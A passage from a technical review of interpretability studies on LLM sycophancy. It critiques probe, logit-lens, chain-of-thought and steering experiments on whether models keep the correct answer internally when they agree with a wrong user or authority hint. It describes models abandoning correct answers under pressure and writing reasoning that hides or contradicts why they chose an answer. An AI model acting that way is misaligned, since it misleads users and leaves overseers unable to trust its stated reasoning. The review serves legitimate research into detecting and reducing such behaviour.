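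To test whether the heads were necessary, Pandey replaced their outputs with averages. Agreement rose by only 3.5 points in Llama-3.1-70B, with a confidence interval from −10 to +17, and by 3 points in Llama-3.3-70B. He attributes the first result to redundancy, since the 57 heads make up about 1% of the total and other components may do the same work when they are missing. This is plausible, but we would see the same result if the heads mattered little. For the second model, he points to its low starting agreement rate of 3.5%, which would hide a fall but not the rise that silencing these heads causes in most other models. Projecting out the sycophancy direction raised that model's agreement by 27 points, so there was room for an increase. He didn't check whether removing the direction also damaged the model's handling of unrelated text.

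Both of these models come from the same family. Pandey also uses only single-turn user prompts, so he doesn't test a model that answers correctly and then backs down when the user objects. Chen and colleagues found that a model's response to content-free pushback depends on largely different heads from its response to a stated opinion, so Pandey's shared heads may play a different role in responding to such pushback, or no role.

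## Whether the correct answer can still be read after the model agrees

The attention heads Pandey identified respond to false claims on average, but this doesn't establish what a model's activations contain when it agrees with one. Joswin and colleagues applied probes only to runs in which a wrong hint, attributed to a board-certified physician, had changed the model's answer to a medical question. They conclude that the hint erases the correct answer from the model's internal representations.

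### The case for erasure

They first used the logit lens to track the probabilities of the correct letter and the hinted letter across layers, on questions where the hint had flipped the model's answer. They define the crossover as the first layer from which the hinted letter's probability stays at least 0.05 above the correct letter's. It falls at layer 17 in Llama-3.1-8B, layer 28 in Gemma-2-9B and layer 29 in Qwen3-8B. Before the crossover, each letter's probability is nearly the same with and without the hint.

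This definition doesn't require the correct letter to have led at any earlier layer, so a late crossover doesn't necessarily indicate override. Two of the crossover layers also match the layers where Chen and colleagues found that the last position first acquires an answer's letter, which are layer 17 in Llama and layer 28 in Gemma. The crossover may therefore be the first point where the lens can show any letter, with the hinted one ahead from the start.

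The main evidence for erasure comes from probes. Joswin and colleagues trained two classifiers, one linear and one a small neural network, on plain runs to predict which of the four letters was correct, then applied them to runs with the hint. The neural network can detect patterns that a linear classifier can't. On Gemma's flipped questions, the accuracy of both fell from above 90% to about 5% after the crossover. On questions where Gemma resisted the hint, it stayed close to perfect. The other two models showed the same pattern. The argument for erasure is that the neural network should still have found the answer if it had merely moved into a different format.

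### What a score below chance means

A probe with no information about the correct letter would be right about 25% of the time, so one that scores 5% must be picking wrong letters systematically. Joswin and colleagues attribute this to the activations now encoding the hinted answer where the probe was trained to read the correct one. This plausibly explains the score, but it doesn't imply that the correct answer is gone.

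The problem lies in the training data. When a model answers correctly in a plain run, the correct letter is also the letter it is about to give, so a probe can score above 90% by reading either. On a flipped question the two differ, and a probe that reads the coming answer would score close to 0%. On a resisted question they coincide again, and it would score close to 100%. The results fit this pattern well. The neural network is no better protected, because it learned from the same labels. (If the training data included questions that the model got wrong, the labels would have differed on those, but the paper doesn't say whether it did.)

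The answer a model is about to give is also easy to read from its activations. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes an experiment by Long and colleagues, who told models to answer truthfully, told them to answer deceptively, or gave neither instruction. Linear probes predicted the instructed output in all three conditions. Their accuracy peaked around layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 21 in Gemma-2-9B, several layers before the crossovers in the medical experiment.

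One of Joswin's results fits this explanation less well. The probes' accuracy on flipped questions fell less when the hint came from someone less senior. A probe that read only the coming answer should do equally badly on flipped questions whoever gave the hint. Perhaps the hinted letter was ahead of the other options by a smaller margin in these cases, which would make the coming answer harder to read. The samples were also much smaller, with 117 flipped questions for a third-year medical student and 68 for a first-year.

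Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows how misleading a score below chance can be. In his experiment, the system prompt tells the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report it correctly to an ally and give the opposite value to a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are identical. On rival trials they are opposites, so for any probe trained only on ally trials,

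AUROC as a truth probe + AUROC as a probe for the prescribed answer = 1

Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for playing this game until it gave rivals the false answer every time. A truth probe trained on ally trials then scored 0.006 on rival trials at the final layer, averaged over three training runs. A new probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. The truth could therefore still be read from them, although by Joswin's reasoning the first probe's score would mean it had been erased.

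The new probe had about twice as many training examples, and Jayabahu didn't compare the probes using equal numbers. That weakens any claim about why the new one did better, but it could hardly have ranked every trial correctly if the bit had been missing. A more serious limitation for the medical case is that the prompt states the bit outright, so the probe may be reading a copy retained from the prompt, whereas a model has to recall or work out the answer to a medical question. When Jayabahu made the model infer the bit, none of his versions deceived rivals reliably, so he couldn't run the same test.

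What a wrong probe reveals also depends on the number of options. Reversing a probe that is always wrong gives the right answer when there are two options, but when there are four, a probe that always picks the hinted letter rules out only that letter and gives no information about the other three. Joswin's 5% is therefore compatible with the correct answer being either fully present or absent.

The same data may even contain evidence of override. Joswin and colleagues write that the probes applied to hinted runs "drop sharply from above 0.9" after the crossover. Taken literally, the correct letter was readable in the hinted runs just before the crossover, although the model went on to give another. A probe at that depth can't have been reading the final answer. Since layers only add to the residual stream, the information should still be there a few layers later unless something cancelled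 it. One could check this with little compute by applying the probe from just before the crossover to later layers.

### Training the probe on flipped questions, and at other positions

To separate the two readings, a probe needs training examples in which the correct letter differs from the one the model is about to give. Researchers could combine plain runs, runs where the user is right, runs where the model resists a wrong opinion and runs where it gives in, and label them all with the correct letter. They would then test the probe on flipped questions that were not in its training data. They should record whether each prediction matches the correct letter, the user's letter or neither.

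The baseline for this test is 33% rather than 25% once the training data include flipped questions. A probe can then learn to detect when the model is about to repeat the user's letter on a question it would otherwise answer correctly, rule out that letter, and guess among the other three. Only a score clearly above 33% would show that the probe can identify the correct answer. If several kinds of probe score near 33% with enough training data, that would be reasonable evidence that the correct answer has been erased at that position.

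Which token position a probe reads may matter more than which probe is used. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) gives the usual reason for reading the last token: it can collect information from the entire prompt. But the last token holds only what attention heads bring to it, and a hint can change what they bring. Joswin and colleagues use the last token for some other measurements, but they don't state which position their probes read or report any comparison between positions.

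In their prompts, the question and options come before the hint, so the hint can't change the activations at those tokens. Any information those activations contain about the correct answer in the plain run is still there in the hinted run, and later layers can still access it. We don't know how much information that is, since the model may not compute an answer until the end of the prompt. A probe at the last option token would show whether it has computed one by then.

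For each flipped question, another of Joswin's experiments replaced the plain run's last-token activation at the crossover layer with the hinted run's, by adding the difference between the two. The model then gave the hinted answer in 63% to 82% of cases, even though the plain prompt contained no hint. This suggests that by the crossover layer, the last position usually contains enough information to determine the wrong answer.

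The average of these differences changed at most 7% of answers, about as many as a random vector did. Joswin and colleagues infer that the signal is specific to each question. It might instead be specific only to the letter named in the hint, because hints name different letters on different questions and averaging could cancel out the signals for those letters. Separate averages for hints naming A, B, C and D would test this.

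### Sycophantic answers and ordinary false statements

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) test whether a model's activations show that the answer it is giving is false, which is easier to detect than the correct letter. They trained probes on five kinds of true and false statements: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. A typical pair is "Paris is the capital of France" and "Berlin is the capital of France". For their main model, Llama-3.3-70B, they averaged the layer 33 activations over the assistant's reply.

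A probe trained on any one of the five kinds of statement worked well on the other four. These probes scored an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic answers, barely better than chance. Yet a probe trained on sycophantic answers scored above 0.95 on new ones. The activations therefore mark sycophantic answers, but in a different way from ordinary false statements.

What that something is depends on how the examples were built. Ying and colleagues first asked Llama multiple-choice science questions with no opinion attached. Then they added a short biography of an expert, such as a physics professor, who favoured one of the answers. Suppose that Llama's plain answer to a question is (A):

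| | Expert's answer | Llama's answer | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run | D | D | Sycophantic |
| Second run | A | A | Honest |

The two runs share the same question and biography, and Llama agrees with the expert in both, so the probe can't succeed by detecting agreement, an expert's presence or a hard question. This is much better than comparing runs that agree with runs that don't. The sycophantic examples come from only the 8.5% of cases in which Llama changed its answer.

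The label records whether an answer differs from the plain answer, which isn't always correct. Ying and colleagues filtered the examples in two ways, first keeping only answers that Llama gave with a probability above 0.5, then keeping only questions that it had originally answered correctly, and the results were similar.

The most interesting possibility is that the probe detects a conflict between Llama's reply and an answer it still represents. It might instead detect that the expert is wrong, which would also require some knowledge of the question. A less interesting possibility is that it detects only how confident Llama is in its reply. If Llama gives (A) with a probability of 0.99 when the expert supports (A), and (D) with a probability of 0.6 when the expert supports (D), a probe could tell the runs apart without any representation of truth. Keeping only answers above 0.5 narrows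 this difference but doesn't remove it. Comparing runs in which the final answers have the same probability would remove it.

At best, the probe shows only whether the stated answer differs from the one the model would have given by itself. In the helium case, it could indicate that (B) is suspect without identifying (D). A model could retain the information that an answer is suspect after losing the information about which other answer was right.

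### What post-training changes

Probes trained on ordinary statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic answers in the base version of Llama-70B and 0.62 in the chat version. For Llama-8B, the scores were 0.74 and 0.59. These probes used a stronger penalty on large weights than those in the main experiment, which may be why the score for the Llama-70B chat version is 0.62 here and about 0.55 there. In two Qwen models, scores were lower in the chat version only with the stronger penalty.

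Ying and colleagues suggest that post-training moves sycophantic answers away from other falsehoods in the model's activations, and that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. The first claim fairly describes the Llama results. The second is speculative, because the signal could move without affecting behaviour. The score for sycophantic answers was also weak before post-training, at 0.74, far below the scores for ordinary statements. Its drop after post-training doesn't mean the information was lost, because a probe trained on sycophantic answers still works well in the chat model.

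A single probe trained on all the datasets did well on each, including sycophancy. Ying and colleagues take this as proof that the model has general truth directions alongside specialised ones. The result shows that one weighted sum of activations can work on all the datasets, but that sum needn't correspond to anything the model represents as a single property. Suppose one number in the activations is high for ordinary false statements and another is high for sycophantic answers. A probe that adds the two will work on both datasets, but one that uses only the first will miss the sycophantic answers. Ying and colleagues themselves suggest that the general directions may be such combinations.

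Their steering test supports that suggestion. On 1,024 factual questions, they steered Llama-3.1-8B along the directions they had found and measured how strongly it preferred the correct answer to a wrong one. The specialised directions raised the log of the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the wrong one's by 0.05 on average, or about 5% in the ratio. The general direction lowered the log ratio by 0.07, and the direction specific to sycophancy lowered it by more. These effects are small, but they give reason not to assume that the model uses everything a probe can read.

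### The dispute over transfer

Pandey reports much better transfer in the opposite direction. He trained probes to tell wrong user opinions from right ones and tested them on his true-or-false statements. The probes scored 0.83 in Gemma-2-2B, 0.84 in Mistral-7B and 0.85 in Qwen3-8B, but only 0.61 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The score also depends on the layer. In Gemma, the probe scored 0.83 at layer 22 and 0.67 at layer 14.

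The reversed direction doesn't account for the disagreement, because Ying's probes transferred poorly both ways. A probe trained on their sycophantic answers scored 0.60 on definitions. But the two experiments measure different things:

| | Ying and colleagues | Pandey |
|---|---|---|
| What the label records | Whether the model's answer departs from its plain answer | Whether the user's claim is wrong |
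| The model's reply | Always agrees with the user | May agree or disagree |
| Where the probe reads | Across the reply | At the last token before the reply |
| Questions | Multiple-choice science | Trivia |

In an appendix, Pandey argues instead that probes fitted to the whole residual stream pick up features specific to each task, so the sycophancy probe and the truth probe are almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. He says a direction computed from the difference between two averages transfers between tasks because it keeps only what they share.

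This contradicts his description of the method two appendices later, where he states that the probes that scored 0.83 to 0.85 were logistic regressions on residual-stream activations. He blames this kind of probe for the failure in Ying's experiment, so the choice of method can't explain why his own probes transferred.

The right angle isn't a good explanation either. Ying and colleagues found that ordinary cosine similarity is close to zero for most pairs of probes, including pairs that transfer almost perfectly. Their probe for definitions scores 0.99 on facts about the world. They get much better predictions from a version that gives more weight to directions along which the activations vary:

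similarity = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

Here a and b are the two probe directions, and Σ is the covariance of the test activations, a measure of how much the activations vary along each direction. This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer scores, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The activations have 8,192 dimensions but vary along fewer than 100, so two probes can differ along thousands of dimensions without affecting their predictions.

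Genadi and colleagues had found little overlap between sycophancy and truth directions. Pandey attributes their result to differences in prompt format, which he says he avoided by using identical templates for both tasks. But the templates he lists are worded differently, and elsewhere in the paper he cites those differences as evidence that the shared heads aren't a product of the template.

A simpler explanation is that the labels differ. Both of Pandey's tasks present a trivia claim and require the model to judge it, and the probe reads the activations before the model replies, so good transfer between the tasks is unsurprising. Ying's probe must detect something wrong with a reply the model is already giving.

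That can't be the whole explanation. When Ying and colleagues keep only questions that Llama first answered correctly, the expert is wrong in every sycophantic run and right in every honest one. If Llama represented the expert's error as it represents any false statement, the ordinary truth probes should have separated the two kinds of run, but they largely failed. The error signal may be weak specifically when the model agrees, which would count against Pandey's account, since his prompts include many cases where it doesn't agree. Alternatively, the signal may fade once the reply begins. Or a probe trained on sentences about Paris may not work on a reply such as "the best answer is (D)", whose truth depends on a list earlier in the prompt. Researchers could check the last possibility by testing the ordinary probes on right and wrong lettered answers with no expert present. Since both studies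 used Llama-3.3-70B, researchers could also apply Pandey's probe to Ying's pairs, before and during the reply.

Qwen3-8B is again Pandey's strongest case, since its replies gave no sign that it could tell correct answers from wrong ones, yet the transfer score of 0.85 suggests that its activations did distinguish them. The probe could have picked up something simpler than truth, such as how naturally an answer fits its question. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) raises this concern about truth probes in general, noting that they may track coherence or likelihood. Using wrong answers that are as plausible as the right ones would make it harder for a probe to pass the test this way.

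### Presence, absence and a change of format

No probe result so far shows that the correct answer disappears when a model agrees with a false claim. If Joswin's probes fail to read the correct answer at the last position, that could mean the answer is missing, or only that the probes were never trained to separate it from the model's output. The hint can't have removed the answer from the tokens that come before it.

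The evidence for presence is better, but it falls short of what people usually mean when they say a model "still knows" the answer. Ying's probe indicates that agreeing with a wrong expert leaves a different trace from agreeing with a right one, but it doesn't recover the correct answer. Neither does Pandey's, which assesses the answer the user supplied. The probe that Sun and colleagues trained may only have detected which option the passage argued for. If a four-way probe found helium in flipped runs at a rate well above one in three, that would be the first direct evidence that the correct answer itself is still present.

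Ying's specially trained probe detects a difference that ordinary truth probes miss, which is most naturally read as a change of format if both probes measure truth. *Not One Belief* shows how uncertain that can be. It trained a probe on Qwen2.5-7B to tell correct first answers from incorrect ones, then applied the probe unchanged after the user's next message. The score fell when the model gave up a correct answer and rose when it corrected a wrong one, as a measure of truth should. But on 79 of 80 questions, the score also rose when the model repeated a wrong answer after the user asked again. The probe seems to track whether the model keeps its answer at least as much as whether the answer is right. Results from Llama-3-8B gave some support for this, but the pattern didn't hold on new questions in four other models, so what a probe measures may have to be established separately for each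 model.

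## What changes when the model reasons in writing first

In most of the experiments so far, the model answers with a single letter, so whatever happens to the correct answer happens within one pass through the layers. Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and each token they write becomes part of the input for the next. If a model writes "two protons, so helium", attention heads can use those words throughout the rest of the response.

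The correct answer can therefore lose its lead partway through the written reasoning, as well as between layers. A model might write three sentences that favour helium, the correct answer, and then one that switches to hydrogen. That would be override between sentences rather than between layers. The reasoning might also favour hydrogen from the first line, or favour helium throughout before the model picks the letter for hydrogen.

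### How reasoning changes the rate of agreement

In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave six models about 3,000 questions with known answers. The models had to either answer directly or reason step by step first. Some prompts included a wrong answer suggested by the user or by "a Stanford professor". The table shows how often each model gave the suggested answer to questions it had answered correctly without a suggestion.

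| Model | User, direct answer | User, after reasoning | Professor, direct answer | Professor, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.3% | 8.2% | 83.9% | 20.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5% | 25.1% | 50.7% | 18.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% | 23.9% | 77.3% | 44.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.9% | 14.5% | 50.4% | 23.3% |
| o3-mini | 5.5% | 1.3% | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% | 17.2% | 16.0% | 25.1% |

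Reasoning lowered agreement in five models and raised it in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the paper's statement that reasoning helps "across all settings" is too strong. The o3-mini figures are also hard to interpret because that model reasons privately even when the prompt asks for a direct answer.

When a model still followed the suggestion after reasoning, its written reasoning often didn't show why. On factual questions, the reasoning most often supported another answer, or none, and the model then gave the suggested one anyway. Less often, the model made a calculation error or invented a fact that led to the suggested answer. On matters of opinion, it usually listed only the advantages of the suggested option. The length, vocabulary, sentence structure and tone of the reasoning barely changed when the prompt contained a suggestion, so its style gives readers little sign of the suggestion's influence.

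Feng and colleagues call such justifications deceptive. Some may be ordinary mistakes, since models also miscalculate when nobody suggests an answer. Counting the same errors in wrong answers given without a suggestion would show how many the suggestion caused. The text was no more informative when reasoning helped. When the model resisted a suggestion that it had followed in its direct answer, it most often didn't discuss the suggestion.

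### Correct physiology, wrong letter

Joswin and colleagues give a clear example of an abrupt jump to the suggested answer. A 24-year-old man with type 1 diabetes has taken no insulin for three days. He has fruity breath, a fast heartbeat and rapid breathing. The question asks what his urine will show:

| | pH | Bicarbonate | Ammonium | Potassium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A, correct | Low | Low | High | High |
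| Option C, hinted | Low | High | Normal | High |

Without a hint, Gemma-2-9B diagnoses diabetic ketoacidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood. It derives low pH and bicarbonate and high ammonium and potassium, and it picks A. When the prompt adds that a board-certified physician thinks the answer is C, the model writes the same diagnosis and again derives low bicarbonate and high ammonium, but it answers C, which contradicts both values.

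The correct physiology is in the model's own text when it chooses the letter, so erasure can't describe this response. The model fails at the last step, when it has to match what it has worked out to an option. The logit lens couldn't rule out the same kind of failure in the helium case. This example doesn't refute Joswin's claim of erasure in general, because that claim is based on probes of runs in which the model gave only a letter. The researchers also selected this single example for readability, and they don't report how often the pattern occurs.

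In another of their examples, the hint changes the reasoning itself. A newborn's nappies smell of caramel, which Qwen3-8B correctly attributes to maple syrup urine disease when there is no hint. When the hint says that the physician favours a treatment for phenylketonuria, the model writes that the smell points to that disorder instead. This response is consistent, so only a reader who knows the medicine would notice the error, whereas anyone who compares the ketoacidosis reasoning with option C can see the contradiction.

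### How often the reasoning and the answer disagree

In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) counted such cases in five recent models that reason about images. The questions were about images ranging from mathematical figures to pathology slides, and the researchers kept only those that a model answered correctly without pressure. They then had the user assert a wrong answer in one of five ways, such as stating it flatly or appealing to authority. A panel of language models judged whether the model gave in during its reasoning and whether it did so in its final answer.

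| Model | Reasoning and answer both gave in | Reasoning gave in, answer correct | Only the answer gave in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 58.8% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 42.5% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.9% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| Grok 4.2 Reasoning | 36.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.6% | 0.7% | 0.5% |

These figures are for single-turn prompts. The reasoning and the answer can differ in whether they accept the user's claim, but they rarely do. In every model, no more than about 3% of the answers that matched the user's claim followed reasoning that the judges considered sound. Feng, by contrast, found that inconsistency was the most common pattern on factual questions. The two studies differ in their models, tasks and labelling. Islam's judges also saw the reasoning and the answer together, so a wrong answer may have made them more critical of the reasoning.

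Islam and colleagues tested whether the reasoning determines the answer, using questions on which a model had given in to all five kinds of pressure. They replaced its reasoning with the correct reasoning it had written without pressure, left the user's claim in the prompt, and let the model write only the final answer. Across the three models they could test this way, the replacement corrected 79.2% of the answers to mathematics problems but only 31.4% of the answers to pathology questions.

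As with activation patching, a recovery can't show that the pressured run contained the correct answer. The inserted reasoning may even state the answer outright, and the model could copy it. This makes the failures more striking. In over two thirds of the pathology cases, the model was given its own correct reasoning and still didn't answer correctly. Gemma failed similarly in the ketoacidosis case.

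### Sentences that turn the answer

If the answer changes during the reasoning, researchers should be able to find where. In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocoń (2026) looked for the sentences responsible for the change in four reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used school science questions that each model answered correctly in at least six of ten attempts. Suggesting a wrong answer alone rarely changed the models' answers, so in the prompts the user first talked about a personal worry or experience, then asked the question and proposed a wrong answer.

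For each sentence in a response, the researchers restarted the model 20 times from just before the sentence and 20 times from just after it:

importance = share of correct answers from before − share of correct answers from after

If 18 of 20 restarts from before a sentence reach the correct answer and 6 of 20 restarts from after it do, the sentence's importance is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. A sentence that scores at least 0.5 is a sycophantic anchor, and one that scores −0.5 or less is a correct anchor.

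In one example, a user whose grandmother comes from a village destroyed by a tsunami suggests that tidal waves and sedimentation are the most common events at the edges of tectonic plates. The model at first favours the correct answer, earthquakes and volcanoes. Its fifth sentence mentions the village and leans toward tidal waves, and the log of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities drops from +5.4 to −2.4. This is override in the strict sense, occurring in the written reasoning. But the next sentence raises the log ratio by 2.4, back to about even, so the paper's word for what an anchor does, "commits", is too strong here.

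Linear probes on the activations at the end of each sentence distinguished sycophantic from correct anchors with a balanced accuracy of 74% to 85%. (Balanced accuracy averages the scores on the two classes, so chance is 50%.) Duszenko and colleagues also trained probes on the last token of the prompt, before any reasoning, and compared probes with a classifier that sees only weighted word counts:

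| Model | Probe at end of prompt | Probe at anchor | Probe in text comparison | Word counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 55.1% | 72.9% | 91.9% | 76.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.2% | 74.1% | 74.0% | 74.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 68.3% | 76.8% | 75.2% | 72.3% |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 66.7% | 78.4% | 67.2% | 75.9% |

(The text comparison uses a lower importance threshold of 0.2, so its probe scores differ from those at the anchor.)

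Duszenko and colleagues describe the prompt scores as close to chance and conclude that agreement builds up during the reasoning. That is a fair reading for Llama, but in the smallest Qwen model, the prompt probe's accuracy is already about two thirds as far above chance as the anchor probe's. The restarts test this more directly. If nearly all 20 attempts from the beginning end in the user's answer, the prompt has largely determined the answer, even if a linear probe can't detect it there.

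In Llama, the probe beat word counts by 15.2 points. The paper attributes this gap to an internal state that isn't visible in the text, probably active suppression of the correct answer. But word counts ignore word order, while the activation at the end of a sentence can reflect the whole conversation. It would be fairer to compare the probe with a language model that reads the same conversation. Even if the probe clearly did better, that wouldn't show that the state it detects is suppression.

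In Falcon, word counts beat the probe by 8.7 points. Falcon combines attention with state-space layers, which carry a running summary of the text forward, and Duszenko and colleagues suggest that the missing signal is in that summary. The Falcon results are too inconsistent to support this. The paper takes the model's 79.3% accuracy on sycophantic versus correct anchors from layer 34, but elsewhere it reports exactly 50% for the same layer. A probe that gives every sentence the same label would score exactly 50%, so some of the Falcon probes may have failed to train.

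The anchor counts are also a problem, because they imply that Llama's 101 sycophantic responses contain about 14 sycophantic anchors each, in reasoning that averages about 20 sentences. For accuracy to fall by half 14 times, it would have to keep recovering in between, but the 360 correct anchors allow for few recoveries. If the labels mark most sentences in a response that goes wrong, the probe may detect that the response is going wrong rather than identify the sentence that caused this.

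The paper also reports that 87% of sycophantic responses contain a strong anchor, compared with 13% of correct ones, and concludes that sycophantic reasoning depends on single sentences while correct reasoning is spread out. The screening could produce much of this gap. If a model starts with an 80% chance of answering correctly, that chance has to drop a long way for the model to end up wrong, but it can rise by at most 20 points. That rise is too small to count as a correct anchor, so a correct anchor can appear only if the model's accuracy falls first.

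### Layer readings at ten points

Feng and colleagues followed the change inside three open models with the tuned lens. They divided each piece of reasoning into ten equal parts and compared the logit of the answer the model gave without a suggestion with that of the suggested answer. They grouped the responses by whether the direct answer and the reasoned answer followed the suggestion:

| Direct answer | Answer after reasoning | Lens readings during the reasoning |
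|---|---|---|
| Followed | Followed | Lean increasingly toward the suggestion |
| Followed | Resisted | Start toward the suggestion, end against it |
| Resisted | Followed | Start against the suggestion, end toward it |
| Resisted | Resisted | Stay against it |

They conclude that sycophancy develops during the reasoning and isn't fixed by the prompt. Much of this pattern follows from the grouping itself, because the direct answer indicates where the model leans at the start and the reasoned answer indicates where it leans at the end. The models also always chose their most probable next token, so the prompt did determine the whole response. The readings can show only that the eventual answer wasn't yet ahead when the reasoning began.

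In the third group, the model's original answer leads early in the text and loses later, which still looks like override. This group includes matters of opinion and questions where the original answer was wrong, so it doesn't show how often a correct answer loses its lead this way.

### A decision or the next word

A probe reading taken in the middle of reasoning may reflect the word the model is about to write rather than a decision about the answer. Just before a model writes "hydrogen", its activations must contain what it needs to produce that word, even if the sentence goes on to reject hydrogen. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested how easily one could mistake this for a decision. They gave models logic puzzles with several candidate answers and no user opinion, and kept only the responses that reached the correct answer. At the token just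 before the first mention of a wrong candidate, they trained one probe to predict the candidate about to appear and another to predict the final answer.

In Qwen3.5-4B, the probe for the next candidate was right 96.6% of the time (chance was 23.4%), while the probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, barely above chance (18.6%). Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The final answer did become readable just before the model wrote it in its conclusion. In Qwen, the probe's accuracy rose from 18.2% sixteen tokens before the answer to 85.7% one token before it.

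In an exploratory test, the researchers replaced the activation before one candidate's name with the one from before another's. The model then wrote the other candidate's name in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% without the swap.

This pattern didn't hold when Qwen3-8B reasoned about MMLU questions. The final answer was much easier to read with a probe than the next option mentioned, and it was readable even before the model had named any option. The model, task, positions and type of probe all differed from the puzzle experiment, so Han and colleagues can't say what reversed the result. An early, readable answer may reflect the eventual choice in some settings, but researchers have to check each setting separately.

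For sycophancy, the check would mean training both probes on reasoning that discusses the user's claim. If a model writes "the user suggests hydrogen, but", the reading for hydrogen will be strong just before the word "hydrogen", even though the model hasn't agreed with the user. A strong reading for helium just before the model mentions and dismisses it is also poor evidence that helium was ever the model's answer. The accuracy of Duszenko's probes rose fastest over the last five tokens of an anchor, which could reflect the anchor sentence's wording as much as a growing commitment.

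When the model answers with a single letter, this check isn't possible at the last position, because the final answer is also the next token. If a probe detects B there, it could be detecting a choice the model has already settled on or just the token it is about to output.

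## Steering activations away from agreement

Probes show what can be read from a model's activations, while steering tests whether pushing the activations along a chosen direction changes the answer.

### How researchers build a steering vector

The usual vector is a difference of means at one layer, as in the work of Yang and colleagues:

v = average activation when the model agrees − average activation when it doesn't

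Researchers add a multiple of v to the activation h at that layer:

steered h = h + α · v

A negative α moves the activation away from agreement. For example, if the two averages are (5, 2) and (3, 2), then v is (2, 0), and with α = −1 an activation of (6, 4) becomes (4, 4).

The other common choice for v is the weights of a linear probe trained to separate the two kinds of run. This vector can differ a lot from the difference of means, which points from the centre of one group to the centre of the other. A probe may rely mostly on a feature that barely varies but separates the groups cleanly. Pushing activations along the probe's direction may then do little, or may produce activations that never occur in normal use.

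Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used the difference of means to compute steering vectors for two Llama 2 chat models. The prompts in each pair contain the same two-option question and differ only in the final answer letter. When a user proposed eating only dessert, the 7-billion-parameter model praised the idea if the vector was added and warned about sugar and fat if it was subtracted. The multiple-choice results were weaker. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the average probability of the sycophantic answer was 0.63 without steering, 0.56 with the vector subtracted and 0.60 with it added, although adding it should have raised the probability. Most of these questions concerned political or professional opinions, so there was no correct answer for steering to restore.

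*Persona Vectors* (Runjin Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) automated the procedure. Its pipeline takes a written description of a trait, generates contrasting responses and computes a vector from them. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) credit this method with causal control of sycophancy, but question whether the vector needs to be specific to sycophancy.

They took ready-made vectors for general roles, such as Skeptic and Judge, and tested them on philosophical questions where the user states a view. Qwen3-32B sided with the user 84% of the time. A contrastive sycophancy vector lowered this by 20.9 percentage points and the Skeptic vector by 18.1, even though the two vectors were almost at right angles. The contrastive vector lowered the log-odds of the agreeing answer by 1.97, but random vectors of the same length also lowered them by 1.10 on average.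 In Gemma-2-27B, random vectors lowered them by only 0.22, compared with 0.88 for the contrastive vector. A vector's success in Qwen is therefore especially weak evidence of how the unsteered model comes to agree.

### Steering attention heads after pushback

In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi and colleagues study how Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B respond to pushback that gives no reasons. The models first answer questions from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The user then writes "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", and the researchers count how many correct first answers turn into wrong ones.

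The researchers trained probes to distinguish replies in which the model gave in from replies in which it didn't. In Gemma, the best probe on the residual stream was 99.6% accurate, and the best one on the feed-forward blocks was 97.3% accurate. Only a small group of attention heads, mostly in the middle layers, had probes that did well. The researchers then steered each kind of component along its probe's weights. They compared this with steering along random directions and with using a system prompt to tell the model to stay truthful and not to agree with incorrect statements.

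| | Gemma: correct answers flipped | Gemma: accuracy after pushback | Llama: correct answers flipped | Llama: accuracy after pushback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 40.7% | 42.6% | 51.7% | 37.2% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 48.1% | 37.5% | 48.2% |
| Selected heads steered | 34.4% | 53.6% | 25.0% | 49.3% |
| Heads steered in a random direction | 45.1% | 42.7% | 42.7% | 39.0% |
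| Residual stream steered | 41.2% | 46.9% | 44.2% | 39.0% |
| Feed-forward blocks steered | 43.9% | 39.6% | 44.4% | 39.8% |

Steering the selected heads produced the fewest flips in both models, but the evidence is stronger for Llama than for Gemma. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 164 questions, a fifth of the benchmark. If that is the size, Gemma's flips went from 35 of 86 correct first answers to 31 of 90, a difference that chance could easily produce. Llama's went from 44 of 85 to 21 of 84, which is unlikely to be due to chance. However, part of Llama's improvement doesn't depend on the steering direction, since pushing the heads in a random direction also lowered its flip rate, to 42.7%.

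The plain instruction compares better with steering on accuracy than on flip rates. After pushback, steering was more accurate by 5.5 points in Gemma but by only 1.1 points, or two questions, in Llama. The instruction also improved the accuracy of first answers, to 62.8% in Gemma and 58.5% in Llama, compared with 54.8% and 51.2% under steering. A user who never objects would therefore get better answers with the instruction.

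Llama's gain came from keeping more of its correct answers, 63 instead of 41, while the number of wrong answers it corrected after pushback fell only from 20 to 18. Gemma kept eight more correct answers and corrected ten more wrong ones, so over half of its gain came from correcting errors rather than resisting the user.

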